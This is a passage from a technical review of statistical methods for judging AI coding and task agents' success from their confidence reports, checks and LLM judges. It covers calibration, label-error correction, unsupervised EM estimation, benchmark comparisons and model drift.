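which gives a 95% interval from about 1.2 to 1.9 for the ratio and from 34% to 44% for the posterior. The ratio for the lower report is less certain, with an interval from 0.31 to 0.80, because only 15 working patches received such a report.

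Even these intervals are too narrow if the tasks resemble each other. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on 40 code repositories with ten tasks each. An analysis that treated all the tasks as independent wrongly found a difference between systems in 19% of simulations, while one that allowed for similarity between tasks from the same repository did so in 3.5%.

The intervals are also designed to be calculated only once. In another simulation, Ameur and colleagues recalculated a nominal 95% interval for an agent's success rate after every task, up to 3,000 tasks. In only 54% of the runs, every recalculated interval contained the true rate. With a wider type of interval designed for continuous monitoring, this rose to 99.5% of the runs.

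### Two ways to fit the model

The calculation above follows the generative route. Like one of the forensic methods, it fits one distribution to messages from tasks that succeeded and another to messages from tasks that failed. For a stated confidence, the developer can count reports in bins, as in the table. For a check that passes or fails, each distribution is a Bernoulli distribution, whose only parameter is the pass rate. Vazhentsev and colleagues note that a failed check can be evidence of success if agents that eventually succeed tend to see more failed checks.

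For a continuous score $u$, Vazhentsev and colleagues fit a Gaussian, or bell curve, to each outcome. With means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ for success and failure and standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$, the log likelihood ratio is

$$\log\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_1}+\frac{(u-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2}-\frac{(u-\mu_1)^2}{2\sigma_1^2}$$

This formula can treat very high confidence as evidence of failure. Suppose an agent's stated log-odds average 3 for working patches, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and average 2 for failing patches, with a standard deviation of 1. A report of 95% then has a likelihood ratio of about 3.1 in favour of success, but a report of 99% has a ratio of about 0.36, which favours failure, because the wider curve for failures is higher at that point. The agent may really be wrong more often when it is most certain, but the reversal could also come entirely from the assumed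 shape of the curves. If both curves share one standard deviation, the log likelihood ratio is a straight line in $u$ and no reversal can occur. A stated confidence of 100% is also a problem for bell curves, because its log-odds are infinite.

The discriminative route estimates $q(y\mid z)$, the probability of each outcome given the message, and then divides out the base rate in the log. In the table, 45 of the 115 confident reports came with working patches, so $q$ is 39%. Dividing the odds of 45 to 70 by the base-rate odds of 60 to 140 gives 1.5 again. The two routes always agree on raw counts but differ once the developer assumes a shape for the curves.

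Platt scaling assumes that the log-odds of success are a linear function, $a+bs$, of the score $s$. It estimates only two numbers, so it works with fairly short logs, but it misrepresents any agent that succeeds equally often when it says 95% and 100% but at a very different rate when it says 80%. Isotonic regression assumes only that success becomes no less frequent as the score rises. If an agent succeeded on 4 of 10 tasks where it said 80% and 3 of 10 where it said 90%, the method merges the two groups and assigns both 35%. It can fit any non-decreasing curve, but it overfits short logs. If the agent succeeded on the four tasks where its scores were highest, it assigns such scores a 100% probability of success, which implies an infinite likelihood ratio.

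The generative route needs enough successes and enough failures, but their proportions don't matter, so a developer can assemble 100 of each from a much larger archive. The discriminative route needs the base rate of the cases used for fitting, but it can take several features at once without modelling how they relate to each other. If a visible test result and a stated confidence largely repeat the same information, a logistic regression on both can give them less weight, while multiplying two separate tables counts the information twice.

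### Short logs

A new agent may have a log of only 20 tasks, six of them successes. If it never reported confidence below 90% on those six, the raw counts give any report below 90% a likelihood ratio of zero, so a single one would rule out success. Vazhentsev and colleagues avoid this with Laplace smoothing, which adds one imaginary pass and one imaginary fail to the counts for each outcome.

Smoothing can produce a misleading likelihood ratio when one outcome is rare. Suppose a log holds 3 successes and 97 failures, and every program passed a syntax check. The smoothed pass rates are 4/5 for successes and 98/99 for failures. The first program to fail the check would then get a likelihood ratio of about 20 in favour of success, although the log contains no evidence for this. The imaginary cases that smoothing adds pull both rates towards 50%, but the rate for successes moves much further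 because it is based on only 3 real cases.

A better approach is to pull each rate towards a sensible starting value. Partial pooling takes that value from other agents:

$$\hat p=\frac{k+m\,r}{n+m}$$

Here $k$ is the number of times the new agent gave a certain report in $n$ cases with a given outcome, $r$ is the average rate of that report among other agents for the same outcome, and $m$ is the weight given to $r$, measured as a number of imaginary cases. Laplace smoothing is the special case with $r=1/2$ and $m=2$.

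Suppose other agents report at least 90% confidence for 80% of their working patches, and $m$ is 20. If a new agent has done so for 3 of its 6 working patches, its estimated rate is 73%. If it later reaches 300 of 600, the estimate is 51%, and the other agents' data barely affect it. The right value of $m$ depends on how much agents differ, so estimating it requires logs from several of them. If they all behave alike, $m$ should be large.

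Vazhentsev and colleagues use a related method to adapt a fitted Gaussian to a new setting. For each outcome, they start from the old mean $\mu$ and move it towards $\bar u$, the average score in $n$ newly labelled runs:

$$\mu'=\mu+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2/n}\,(\bar u-\mu),\qquad \tau^2=\max\{0,\,(\bar u-\mu)^2-s^2/n\}$$

where $s^2$ is the variance among the new runs. If the old mean is 3 and ten new runs average 2 with a variance of 1, the mean moves nine tenths of the way, to 2.1. If the new runs average 2.8, chance could easily explain the difference, and the mean stays at 3. The method accepts as few as two labelled runs per outcome, which seems too few. If their scores happen to be nearly identical, $s^2$ is close to zero and the formula moves almost the whole way to them.

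Unlabeled runs can also help. Vazhentsev and colleagues rescale a new agent's scores so that their mean and spread match those of the agents used for fitting. This corrects for an agent that gives higher scores at the same success rate. But if its scores are higher because it succeeds more often, the rescaling removes a real difference.

### One model for each configuration

In these calculations, "the agent" includes more than the language model. *Bayesian-Agent* (2026) defines the reliability of a reusable skill (a set of instructions for a kind of task) as conditional on the model, the prompt, the retrieved context, the tools and the verifier that supplies feedback. Changing any of these can change how much evidence a report provides. If a developer adds "do not report above 90% unless you have run the tests" to the prompt, confident reports become rarer and probably stronger evidence,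 so the old ratio of 1.5 no longer applies. Ghosh and colleagues asked the same models for their confidence in three ways and found only weak agreement between the results, which shows how much the prompt alone can matter.

Taken literally, this would mean starting a new log after every software update. Partial pooling is a compromise in which the developer treats the updated agent as new but starts from the previous version's rates. The old log still influences the estimates, but less so as new results arrive. Papamarkou and colleagues also recommend checking calibration continually on recent tasks, and weakening the Bayesian updates when the check shows that an agent's behaviour has drifted.

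### Wrong and missing labels

Many tasks have no test suite, so developers often ask another language model to judge the result. If the judge mislabels 10% of successes and 10% of failures in the 200-task log, regardless of what the agent reported, the estimated likelihood ratio falls from 1.5 to about 1.4. These random mistakes mix successes with failures, which makes the agent's reports look less informative than they are.

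A judge that reads the agent's message can cause the opposite error, because the agent's confidence can influence the labels used to test it. Suppose the judge accepts a fifth of the failing patches that came with confident reports and labels every other case correctly. The log then shows 74 successes, 59 of them with confident reports, and the estimated ratio rises to 1.8.

Developers sometimes measure a judge's error rates once, on a sample with expert labels, and use them to correct its verdicts everywhere. If the judge accepts a share $\hat p$ of an agent's runs, the standard correction estimates the true success rate as

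$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p+t-1}{s+t-1}$$

where $s$ is the share of successes the judge accepts and $t$ is the share of failures it rejects. Ameur and colleagues show that this can fail badly when agents differ in the kinds of runs they produce. They cite an analysis of AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-agent runs with expert labels, in which three judges recognized between 84% and 88% of the successes among the shortest third of runs but only 18% to 48% among the longest.

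Suppose a judge accepts 90% of successful runs in the calibration sample but only 50% of those from a new agent with longer runs, and rejects 90% of failures in both cases. If the new agent succeeds 35% of the time, the judge accepts 24% of its runs. Correcting this figure with the calibration sample's rates gives an estimated success rate of 17.5%, half the true rate. An orchestrator that used this estimate as its prior would start out far too pessimistic about the agent.

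Even perfect labels give a misleading estimate if the orchestrator collects them selectively. In the 200-task example, suppose it runs the full tests after every confident report but after only one in five of the others. The labelled log then contains 48 successes and 84 failures, and the estimated ratio for a confident report is 1.1 instead of 1.5. The discriminative estimate is still that 39% of patches with confident reports work. Dividing the odds for 39% by the odds for the labelled cases' base rate, 36%, also gives a ratio of 1.1, but using the true base rate, 30%, gives the correct 1.5.

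If the orchestrator chose the one in five at random, it can repair the log by counting each of those cases five times. Ameur and colleagues recommend designing the labelling around this idea. A developer sends each run to a human with a known probability $\varphi$ and estimates the success rate as

$$\hat\theta=\frac1n\sum_i\left[\hat m_i+\frac{R_i}{\varphi_i}\,(Y_i-\hat m_i)\right]$$

where $\hat m_i$ is a model's prediction for run $i$, $R_i$ is 1 if a human labelled it and 0 otherwise, and $Y_i$ is the human's label. The predictions cover every run, and the labelled runs correct them. The estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are poor, provided that each prediction comes from a model fitted without that run's label and that every run had some chance of selection. In a simulation with four agents, correcting the judge with fixed error rates gave biases of up to 0.245 and never ranked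 the agents correctly in 250 attempts, while random auditing kept the largest bias below 0.003.

Labels are most useful where the outcome is hardest to predict. The best audit rate is proportional to $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$, where $m$ is the predicted chance of success, so the best rate for a run with a 50% chance is about 2.3 times the rate for one with a 5% chance.

Weighting can't correct for selection that nobody recorded. For example, if users report only the failures that cause trouble, the probability that a task gets a label depends on its outcome in an unknown way. Excluding runs also limits a model's scope. Vazhentsev and colleagues fit their main models only to completed runs, so those models don't describe runs that hit a step limit.

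### Learning without labels

Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the true answers. It applied the method to patient records, which contain measurement errors. The manual for Stan, a programming language for statistical models, describes the method as a noisy-measurement model. Each case has a hidden true category, each category has a base rate, and each observer has a table of how often they give each answer for each true category. That table is the kind of observation model an orchestrator needs.

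If $p_k$ is the base rate of category $k$ and $\theta_{jk}(r)$ is the probability that observer $j$ answers $r$ when the truth is $k$, the probability of a set of answers $r_1,\dots,r_J$ to one case is

$$P(r_1,\dots,r_J)=\sum_k p_k\prod_{j=1}^{J}\theta_{jk}(r_j)$$

The product assumes that the observers are conditionally independent. The EM (expectation-maximization) algorithm, which Dawid and Skene called "slow but sure", starts with a guess at the tables and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each category for each case. It then re-estimates the tables with fractional counts, so a patch with an 80% chance of working counts as 0.8 of a success and 0.2 of a failure. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

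It may seem impossible to learn who is right from agreement alone, but three observers can be enough. Consider three agents that each say "works" or "fails", and let $J_j$ be the difference between agent $j$'s rate of saying "works" for working patches and its rate for failing ones. Let $\theta$ be the share of patches that work. Ameur and colleagues give the covariance $c_{jk}$ between two agents' reports and the corresponding three-way quantity $T$, the average product of all three agents' deviations from their own means:

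$$c_{jk}=\theta(1-\theta)J_jJ_k,\qquad T=\theta(1-\theta)(1-2\theta)J_1J_2J_3$$

The orchestrator can measure the left-hand sides without labels. Suppose every covariance is 0.0525 and $T$ is 0.0105. Dividing $T^2$ by the product of the three covariances removes the $J$ terms and leaves $(1-2\theta)^2/[\theta(1-\theta)]=0.76$, so either 30% or 70% of the patches work. If every agent is better than chance, each $J_j$ is positive, and the positive $T$ means that fewer than half of the patches work. In that case, 30% of them work and each $J_j$ is 0.5.

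With two agents, there are only three independent frequencies to measure but five unknowns: the base rate and two error rates for each agent. Walter and Irwig warn that when medical researchers assume a senior clinician never makes a mistake, they bias the error rates estimated for everyone else. Treating the strongest agent as always right, to reduce the number of unknowns, can cause the same bias.

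The data alone can't show which of the two hidden groups is "success", so the method needs an assumption to label them. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) applies the method to language-model judges and chooses the labelling that agrees better with majority votes. A weaker assumption is that a model accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes a small model that meets this condition, having accepted 88% of right answers and 79% of wrong ones. A majority vote over its repeated ratings would still accept most wrong answers.

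It is much harder to drop the assumption of conditional independence. Chen and colleagues prove that if the models' errors can depend on each other in any way, unlabelled reports are compatible with every success rate from 0% to 100%. This is because the pattern of answers could be the same for successes and failures, with all the agreement coming from the models' shared habits. Outside evidence can narrow the range. In the 200-task log, 57.5% of reports were confident. If the developer knew only that at least 75% of working patches and at most 50% of failing ones get a confident report, the success rate could be anywhere from 15% to 77%.

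When some observers share errors but the method assumes they don't, it usually underestimates the error rates of the dependent observers and overestimates those of the independent ones. Torrance (1994) found this in a master's thesis on medical tests. If three agents use the same underlying model and a fourth uses a different one, the method will tend to give the three too much weight and the fourth too little.

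The method also assumes that the truth falls into distinct categories. *AGORA* (2026) points out that if quality is really a continuous scale, the estimates settle on whichever set of categories best approximates it. This matters when judging essays, but not when checking whether a patch passes its tests.

### The jury method

Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, apply a simplified version to language models that answer the same question. Each model $e$ gives the true answer with probability $\pi_e$ and otherwise picks one of the $m$ other candidate answers at random. This requires only one number per model instead of a full table. The EM algorithm estimates those numbers from unlabelled answers, and each model's vote then gets the weight

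$$w_e=\log\frac{\pi_e\,m}{1-\pi_e}$$

The weight of a vote is a log likelihood ratio that compares the answer the model gave with any other candidate. With four candidates, a vote from a model that is 75% reliable has a likelihood ratio of 9, the same as two agreeing votes from models that are 50% reliable. A model that is less than 25% reliable gets a negative weight, so its vote counts against the answer it gave.

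Rozza and colleagues prove that unlabelled answers determine the models' reliabilities if there are at least three possible answers, the models are conditionally independent and each is equally reliable on every question, and at least three of them perform differently from random guessing. They can even perform worse than guessing, because with three or more options, models that are right more often than chance agree in a different pattern from models that are right less often. The proof fails for two options. On pass/fail questions, three models that are each right 70% of the time agree exactly as often as three that are each right 30% of the time, so the orchestrator has to assume that the models are better than chance.

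The researchers tested nine small models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on 1,560 questions, most of them multiple-choice. They drew eight answers per question from each model and gave the jury each model's distribution of answers. The jury was right 76.9% of the time, compared with 75.0% for the best single model and 63.0% for a majority vote over single answers. The same weighting formula with reliabilities taken from labelled questions was right 76.2% of the time. The jury's 0.7-point lead had an interval of −0.6 to +2.0 points after accounting for the variability of refitting, so labels gave no detectable advantage in this test.

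A fit with a high likelihood can also be badly wrong. When each model gave only one answer, the usual starting point led to a solution with 71% to 75% accuracy, but another solution had a higher likelihood and an accuracy of about 9%. A more thorough search for the maximum would therefore have made the results worse. When each model's eight samples were counted as a single piece of evidence, 58 of 84 groups of three models fell to an average accuracy of 16%. The bad solutions treat the models as usually wrong, so a model's vote for an answer counts against that answer. Rozza and colleagues could detect most of these cases without labels, because the jury's verdicts rarely matched the most common answer.

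The jury's probabilities are also far too high, averaging 99% for its chosen answers, partly because the models share errors that the method treats as independent. To get usable probabilities, a developer still needs some labelled questions for recalibration.

### Where an agent's success rate belongs

In the jury method, a model's general accuracy acts as a likelihood because the model's answer is the evidence. A model that is right 75% of the time is much more likely to answer "B" when B is true than when it is false. An agent's success rate on patches is instead a prior. If an agent solves 30% of its tasks, its next patch has a 30% prior probability of being correct. Updating that probability for a particular patch requires evidence that varies between the agent's successes and failures, such as its report or a test result.

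An agent can therefore be good at solving tasks even if its stated confidence is useless as evidence. If an agent solves 70% of its tasks but always reports 95% confidence, the orchestrator should give it more work and ignore its confidence. The orchestrator should pay attention to the confidence of an agent that solves only 30% of its tasks but rarely sounds confident about a failing patch. A single "reliability" score that combined solve rate with the usefulness of reported confidence would hide this difference.

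Papamarkou and colleagues use success rates for routing, which means choosing which agent gets a task. Their router keeps a probability distribution over each agent's competence, updates it after every completed task, and weighs the predicted chance of success against the agent's cost. One rule they suggest, Thompson sampling, draws a plausible competence for each agent from its distribution and chooses the agent that looks best under those draws. An agent with three successes in four attempts has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets a high draw and receives more work, and the results make its competence less uncertain.

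The routing model includes features of each task because a raw success rate depends on which tasks the agent received. If the router sends one agent mostly small bug fixes, its 70% success rate is a poor prior for its chance of success on a large change to an unfamiliar repository.

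## How well do learned observation models work, and where do they fail?

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested fitted observation models on 15 agent benchmarks. Four involved searching for information, five involved coding, and six involved interactive tasks such as customer service, web browsing and household chores in a simulated home. Five open language models from OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Alibaba's Qwen families attempted the tasks in several harnesses, the programs that run an agent's loop and give it tools. In total, the tests covered 80 combinations of benchmark, model and harness.

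The researchers took two kinds of evidence from each run. One was a set of pass/fail checks, such as whether a search found a document the agent had not seen before, or whether a program passed the public tests. The other was a confidence score, either stated by the model or calculated from its token probabilities. They fitted likelihood ratios for both kinds from labelled runs. Their simpler method, Bayes Fused, adds the checks and one confidence score to the prior log-odds. Structured Bayesian Fusion uses more of the run:

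$$\ell=\ell_0+\Lambda_{\text{length}}+\Lambda_{\text{checks}}+\Lambda_{\text{confidence}}+\Lambda_{\text{last}}$$

Here $\ell_0$ is the prior log-odds, and each $\Lambda$ is a log likelihood ratio or an adjusted version of one. The length term compares how often successful and failed runs have about this many steps. The next two terms summarize the checks and the confidence scores from every step before the last. The final term covers the last step, where the agent usually gives its answer.

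### How well the methods rank runs

The main measure was the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). Imagine discarding runs one by one, starting with those the method trusts least. With a good ranking, the average quality of the remaining runs rises quickly. If $A$ is the area under that quality curve, then

$$\mathrm{PRR}=\frac{A_{\text{method}}-A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}}-A_{\text{random}}}$$

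PRR is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. Vazhentsev and colleagues calculated it only up to the point where half the outputs are discarded, since few users would reject more than half of an agent's work. Like AUROC, PRR measures ranking, not calibration.

| Method | Retrieval | Coding | Interactive | All 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of steps (fewer is better) | 0.396 | 0.121 | 0.336 | 0.280 |
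| Stated confidence alone | 0.479 | 0.197 | 0.147 | 0.252 |
| Token probability alone | 0.259 | 0.293 | 0.182 | 0.240 |
| Bayes Fused with stated confidence | 0.555 | 0.231 | 0.382 | 0.378 |
| Bayes Fused with token probability | 0.355 | 0.338 | 0.404 | 0.369 |
| Logistic regression | 0.498 | 0.277 | 0.496 | 0.424 |
| Structured Bayesian Fusion | 0.515 | 0.306 | 0.526 | 0.450 |

Structured fusion came first overall, but its lead over logistic regression was small. On ALFWorld, the household benchmark, it led by 0.078, with a 95% interval from 0.012 to 0.153. Logistic regression ranked runs better on two computer-use benchmarks, WebArena (0.575 against 0.545) and OSWorld (0.450 against 0.400).

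Bayes Fused performed best on retrieval and coding, but it needed a different confidence score for each. With the same confidence score throughout, it averaged at most 0.378, below logistic regression. Ranking runs by step count worked better on average than ranking them by either confidence score alone.

The checks add most when they provide information that the confidence score lacks. For example, an agent whose searches keep returning the same documents probably doesn't have the evidence for its answer, but it may still state high confidence. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, the checks raised the PRR of stated confidence from 0.320 to 0.443. On DeepSWE, a set of long software tasks, they raised the PRR of token probability from 0.017 to 0.207. No model solved any of the DeepSWE tasks, so the researchers used a weaker definition of success for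 fitting, counting a run as successful if it passed more of the hidden tests than the median run.

Adding evidence can also make the ranking worse. On CRAG, another question-answering benchmark, the checks recorded whether a search ran, returned text and used a new query, but not whether it found a new document. They ranked runs no better than chance, and adding them cut the PRR of stated confidence from 0.474 to 0.391. An uninformative check should have a likelihood ratio of one, which would leave the ranking unchanged. A ratio estimated from a few hundred runs is rarely exactly one, and small errors add up when the method counts the check again at every step.

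Vazhentsev and colleagues also tested a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, as a judge on two benchmarks. It read the task, the final response and the last ten steps, then estimated the chance of success. On ALFWorld its PRR was 0.410, half that of structured fusion. The judge's PRR varied widely with the model being judged, from 0.78 and 0.81 on runs by GPT-OSS-20B itself to 0.17 and −0.11 on runs by a Qwen model. Structured fusion also needed no extra model call, took less than a tenth of a second to fit and added almost nothing to the running time.

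Bayes Fused ranked runs well after only 30 to 50 labelled training runs and came close to its best performance with about 100. Logistic regression was close to random with fewer than 50 and typically needed about 200 to match Bayes Fused. This advantage applies to Bayes Fused, which estimates only a few numbers for each signal. Structured fusion has more parameters, and the researchers suggest that short logs limited its performance on the two smallest coding benchmarks.

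Early evidence predicts a run's outcome poorly, which makes it hard for an orchestrator to know when to stop a failing run early. After two to four steps on WebArena, every method had a PRR below 0.15. After eight steps, structured fusion reached 0.294, compared with 0.545 for completed runs. Partway through DeepSWE tasks, structured fusion had a PRR of 0.310 for the current state of the code but only 0.095 for the final outcome. The current state and the outcome can differ because code that fails the tests now may pass them after another revision.

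### Repeated steps and calibration

Most of the useful evidence in structured fusion came from the last step. When the researchers removed one part at a time on five benchmarks, the average PRR fell from 0.488 to 0.335 without the last step, to 0.470 without the earlier confidence scores, to 0.482 without the earlier checks, and to 0.486 without the length of the run.

Adding up the evidence from earlier steps can greatly overstate the odds of success if those steps mostly repeat the same information. For example, if each of 20 steps adds 0.2 to the log-odds, together they multiply the odds by 55. Structured fusion therefore multiplies each accumulated total by a learned scale and shifts it by a learned constant, a correction called history normalization. With a scale of 0.25 and no shift, the same 20 steps would multiply the odds by only 2.7.

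Without this correction, structured fusion's average PRR fell from 0.488 to 0.412, below the 0.476 that logistic regression averaged on the same five benchmarks. The correction helped most on ALFWorld, where it raised PRR from 0.647 to 0.825, and slightly worsened the ranking on OSWorld. A single scale can't be right for both short and long runs, because repetition grows with the number of steps. Even so, the single scale worked about as well as a correction that used the measured correlation between steps.

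History normalization also made the probabilities better calibrated, reducing the average ECE on ALFWorld and DeepSWE from 0.190 to 0.113. In a comparison on five benchmarks, the average ECE was 0.111 for Bayes Fused with token probability, 0.092 for structured fusion and 0.069 for logistic regression. Structured fusion followed by Platt scaling had the lowest average, 0.056, but Platt scaling was not applied to logistic regression. Bayes Fused did worst on DeepSWE, with an ECE of 0.237.

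A method can therefore use Bayes' rule and rank runs well but still produce probabilities that are off by ten percentage points or more. Platt scaling corrects some of this error, so a developer who needs probabilities should keep some labelled runs for it. All of these tests used single agents. When several agents report on the same task, they can share errors in ways you can't see from a single run.

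### New models and new tasks

Vazhentsev and colleagues then fitted each method in one setting and tested it in another, changing the model, the harness, both, or the dataset within a domain. On average, PRR did not fall for Bayes Fused with stated confidence, but it fell by 0.064 for structured fusion and 0.191 for logistic regression. The differences were largest when the model and harness changed together. In that case, PRR was 0.486 for Bayes Fused with stated confidence, 0.331 for structured fusion and 0.048, which is close to random, for logistic regression. The researchers attribute the larger losses to the more flexible methods overfitting to patterns specific to one model or harness.

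Transfer between WebArena and OSWorld was harder. Bayes Fused with stated confidence kept a PRR of 0.311, but structured fusion fell to 0.190. Counting steps, which requires no fitting, did better than both, at 0.361. Rescaling the new confidence scores to the old scale brought another version of Bayes Fused close to its best result without new labels.

Transfer between household chores in ALFWorld and software repair in DeepSWE mostly failed, with average PRRs for the fitted methods ranging from −0.204 to 0.095. The worst case involved the pass/fail checks. In one ALFWorld setting, ranking runs by the share of checks they passed was almost perfect, with a PRR of 0.93. Using likelihood ratios learned on DeepSWE for three checks common to both benchmarks gave −0.70, close to the reverse of the correct order. An invalid action may be a normal part of exploring a code repository but a sign of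 trouble in a simple household task, in which case the fitted ratio moves the estimate in the wrong direction.

With 10 to 15 labelled runs from the new domain, Bayes Fused overtook the unfitted confidence score, a weak baseline that averaged only 0.19 on the two benchmarks. Rescaling without labels was not enough this time, because it can't show that a signal's relationship to the outcome has reversed.

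The transfer tests measured only ranking, so they could miss a badly wrong prior. An error in the prior shifts the log-odds of every run by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. In one ALFWorld harness, GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in 34% of its completed runs and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in 83%. If an orchestrator switched from the first model to the second but kept the old prior, it would give a run with no informative evidence a 34% chance of success instead of 83%.

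### Phrases as measurements

Most of these methods reduce a model's words to one confidence score. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) instead starts from the probabilities of whole phrases. Suppose a model reads a patient's record and gives "urgent review" a probability of 45% and "immediate escalation" 15%. After a harmless rewording of the prompt, it gives them 20% and 40%. The most likely phrase has changed, but the two phrases mean the same thing and their total probability is still 60%.

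Dixon's method fixes in advance which phrases express which state, adds up the probabilities within each group, and records any probability outside the groups. A second step learns from other cases how these totals relate to the correct posterior. It might convert a 60% total for phrases meaning "the patient needs urgent care" into a 51% probability that the patient needs it.

Both steps can introduce errors, and Dixon derives a limit on the effect of those in the first. If the listed phrases hold at least a share $m$ of the model's probability, and the errors in grouping and measuring them add up to $e < m$, then the errors in the normalized state probabilities add up to at most $2e/m$. With $e=0.03$, the limit is 0.075 when $m=0.8$ and 0.30 when $m=0.2$. An orchestrator should therefore distrust a confident-looking result when the list leaves out most of what the model was likely to write.

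Dixon tested the second step on 520 scenarios simulated from a fixed statistical model, so that the correct posterior for each was known. GPT-4.1-mini and a model that the paper calls GPT-4.0-mini each assessed every scenario five times. Dixon used 240 scenarios to fit the calibration, 80 to choose its settings and 100 to set the width of the uncertainty regions around each estimate. On the last 100, the method recovered the posteriors and the regions reached their intended coverage for both models. In a separate test on summaries of market data, grouped phrase probabilities agreed more closely with manually checked reference answers than did the percentages the same model wrote out.

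Paraphrasing the evidence made little difference, but reordering it still affected the results. Under Bayes' rule, the order of a fixed set of facts should not matter unless the order itself carries information. An orchestrator that uses this method should present evidence in the same order as in the calibration cases, or average over several orders.

Knowing the correct posterior makes the experiment clean but limits what it shows about agents. Nobody knows the correct probability that a particular patch works. A developer only learns later whether it did, and a single pass or fail is a much noisier target than an exact probability, so calibration would need more cases. The output is also a posterior, so an orchestrator must divide out the base rate of the calibration scenarios before applying its own prior.

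### When no calibration can help

Calibration assumes that different situations lead to different reports. *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (Dixon, 2026) examines cases where this assumption fails. Suppose the model's phrases reflect the strength of the evidence but not its direction. The phrase probabilities would then be the same for a patient with a 69% chance of needing urgent care and one with a 31% chance. No calibration curve can separate the two patients, however many cases the developer collects, because it receives the same input for both. The only remedy is a different measurement, such as a new question or a different grouping of phrases.

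Statisticians call this a failure of identification. The agent that writes "99%" about every patch is the simplest example. Less extreme cases are harder to notice, because a model can look well calibrated on average while treating different cases as the same. If two patients whose correct log-odds are 0.4 and 0.5 produce the same phrase probabilities, a good fit returns 0.45 for both, which is useful but doesn't distinguish them.

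A report can also differ between all the cases in principle but vary too little to be useful. In one of Dixon's examples, the log-odds of an "urgent" phrase equal the correct log-odds multiplied by a constant $a$. With $a=1$, a rise in the phrase probability from 50% to 51% means the correct probability has risen by the same amount. With $a=0.05$, the same rise means the correct probability has gone from 50% to 69%, so a small error in measuring the phrase probability causes a large error in the belief.

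Repeated sampling reduces only the random part of that error. Going from 100 to 400 samples halves it, but the estimate is still wrong if a phrase is in the wrong group. Vendors can also hide part of the measurement by returning only the most likely tokens. If the visible "urgent" phrases add up to 52% and another 8% is hidden, the urgent total could be from 52% to 60%. Dixon carries this whole range through the calibration, which gives a set of possible posteriors rather than one. Treating the hidden phrases as impossible would make the result look more precise than it is.

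### Networks for chains of agents

Some systems pass a task through several agents, so an early mistake can cause later stages to fail. A Bayesian network represents such a system as a graph in which each node is a stage that can succeed or fail. Each stage has a table that gives its probability of success for every combination of results from the stages that feed into it.

*Bayesian Uncertainty Propagation for Agentic RAG Pipelines* (Donaldson, Walker and colleagues, 2026) presents a network for a system that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. One agent plans the search, another evaluates the evidence and a third writes the answer. The network takes an uncertainty score from each agent and counts the run as a failure if any stage fails. If the three stages are independent and each has an 80% chance of success, the run has a 51% chance of success.

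The researchers tested the network with two older models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4.1-Nano, on 200 questions each from HotpotQA and StrategyQA. On HotpotQA, the network's ECE was 0.14 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 0.11 for GPT-4.1-Nano. On StrategyQA, it was 0.48 and 0.49, because the network predicted failure for many correct answers. The models were much less accurate on HotpotQA, so the network's good calibration there may mostly come from often predicting failure on a benchmark where the models were often wrong.

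Combining the stages in the network also helped little. On HotpotQA the network's AUROC was 0.72 for both models, compared with 0.70 and 0.71 for the answer-writing agent's score alone. On StrategyQA the network did worse than that single score. The planner's score had AUROCs of 0.41 and 0.47 there, below chance, but the fixed rule could still reject an answer because of it. A fitted observation model could have learned to ignore the planner's score.

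*Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (Custers and Aslansefat, 2026) applied a similar network to insurance risk modelling. Four agents prepared the data, built a model, reviewed the work and explained the result. The researchers converted each agent's token probabilities into a chance of success and combined these chances into a certainty for the whole workflow. They tested the system with three small language models, first on the original data and then on 20 datasets they had altered, in most cases by introducing errors.

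| Language model | Certainty, original data | Certainty, altered data | Errors detected by the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.73 | 0.73 | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.56 | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.60 | 0.58 | 90% |

The models' certainty barely changed when the data were bad, and the model with the highest certainty caught the fewest errors. When the researchers heavily corrupted the insurance claim counts, Qwen's certainty was 0.61, slightly above its average on the original data. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the generated text is, raised the predicted chance of success from 59% to 87%, but the paper does not report a matching rise in actual success. Token probabilities measure how predictable the text is, so they can be high even when an agent is reporting on corrupted data.

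The network also leaves out revisions. If the reviewing agent sends work back, the network uses only the version the agent finally accepts. It therefore treats a patch that passed on the first attempt the same as one that passed after five rejections, although the rejections may be evidence about the quality of the final version. Custers and Aslansefat suggest networks that track changes over time as future work.

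### Why a fitted model expires

An observation model describes an agent as it behaved when the developer collected the log. Updating the agent can change its success rate, the meaning of its reports, or both. The transfer tests suggest that a simple model's ranking often holds after a change of language model, but the 34% and 83% success rates in ALFWorld show that the old prior can become badly wrong. A vendor may also change a hosted model without the developer's knowledge. Dixon warns that such drift can invalidate the coverage guarantees of the uncertainty regions, because the guarantees assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases.

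Changing a model's settings can weaken the evidence its confidence provides. Vazhentsev and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-120B at three levels of reasoning effort on two coding benchmarks. The PRR of its token probabilities was 0.340 at low effort, 0.294 at medium and 0.172 at high. For Qwen3.8-27B, the three settings they tried made little difference, with values between 0.261 and 0.280. Depending on the model, a developer who turned up the reasoning effort to get better patches could therefore make an agent's confidence much less informative. New prompts carry the same risk, so Dixon requires fresh validation for any new way of presenting the evidence.

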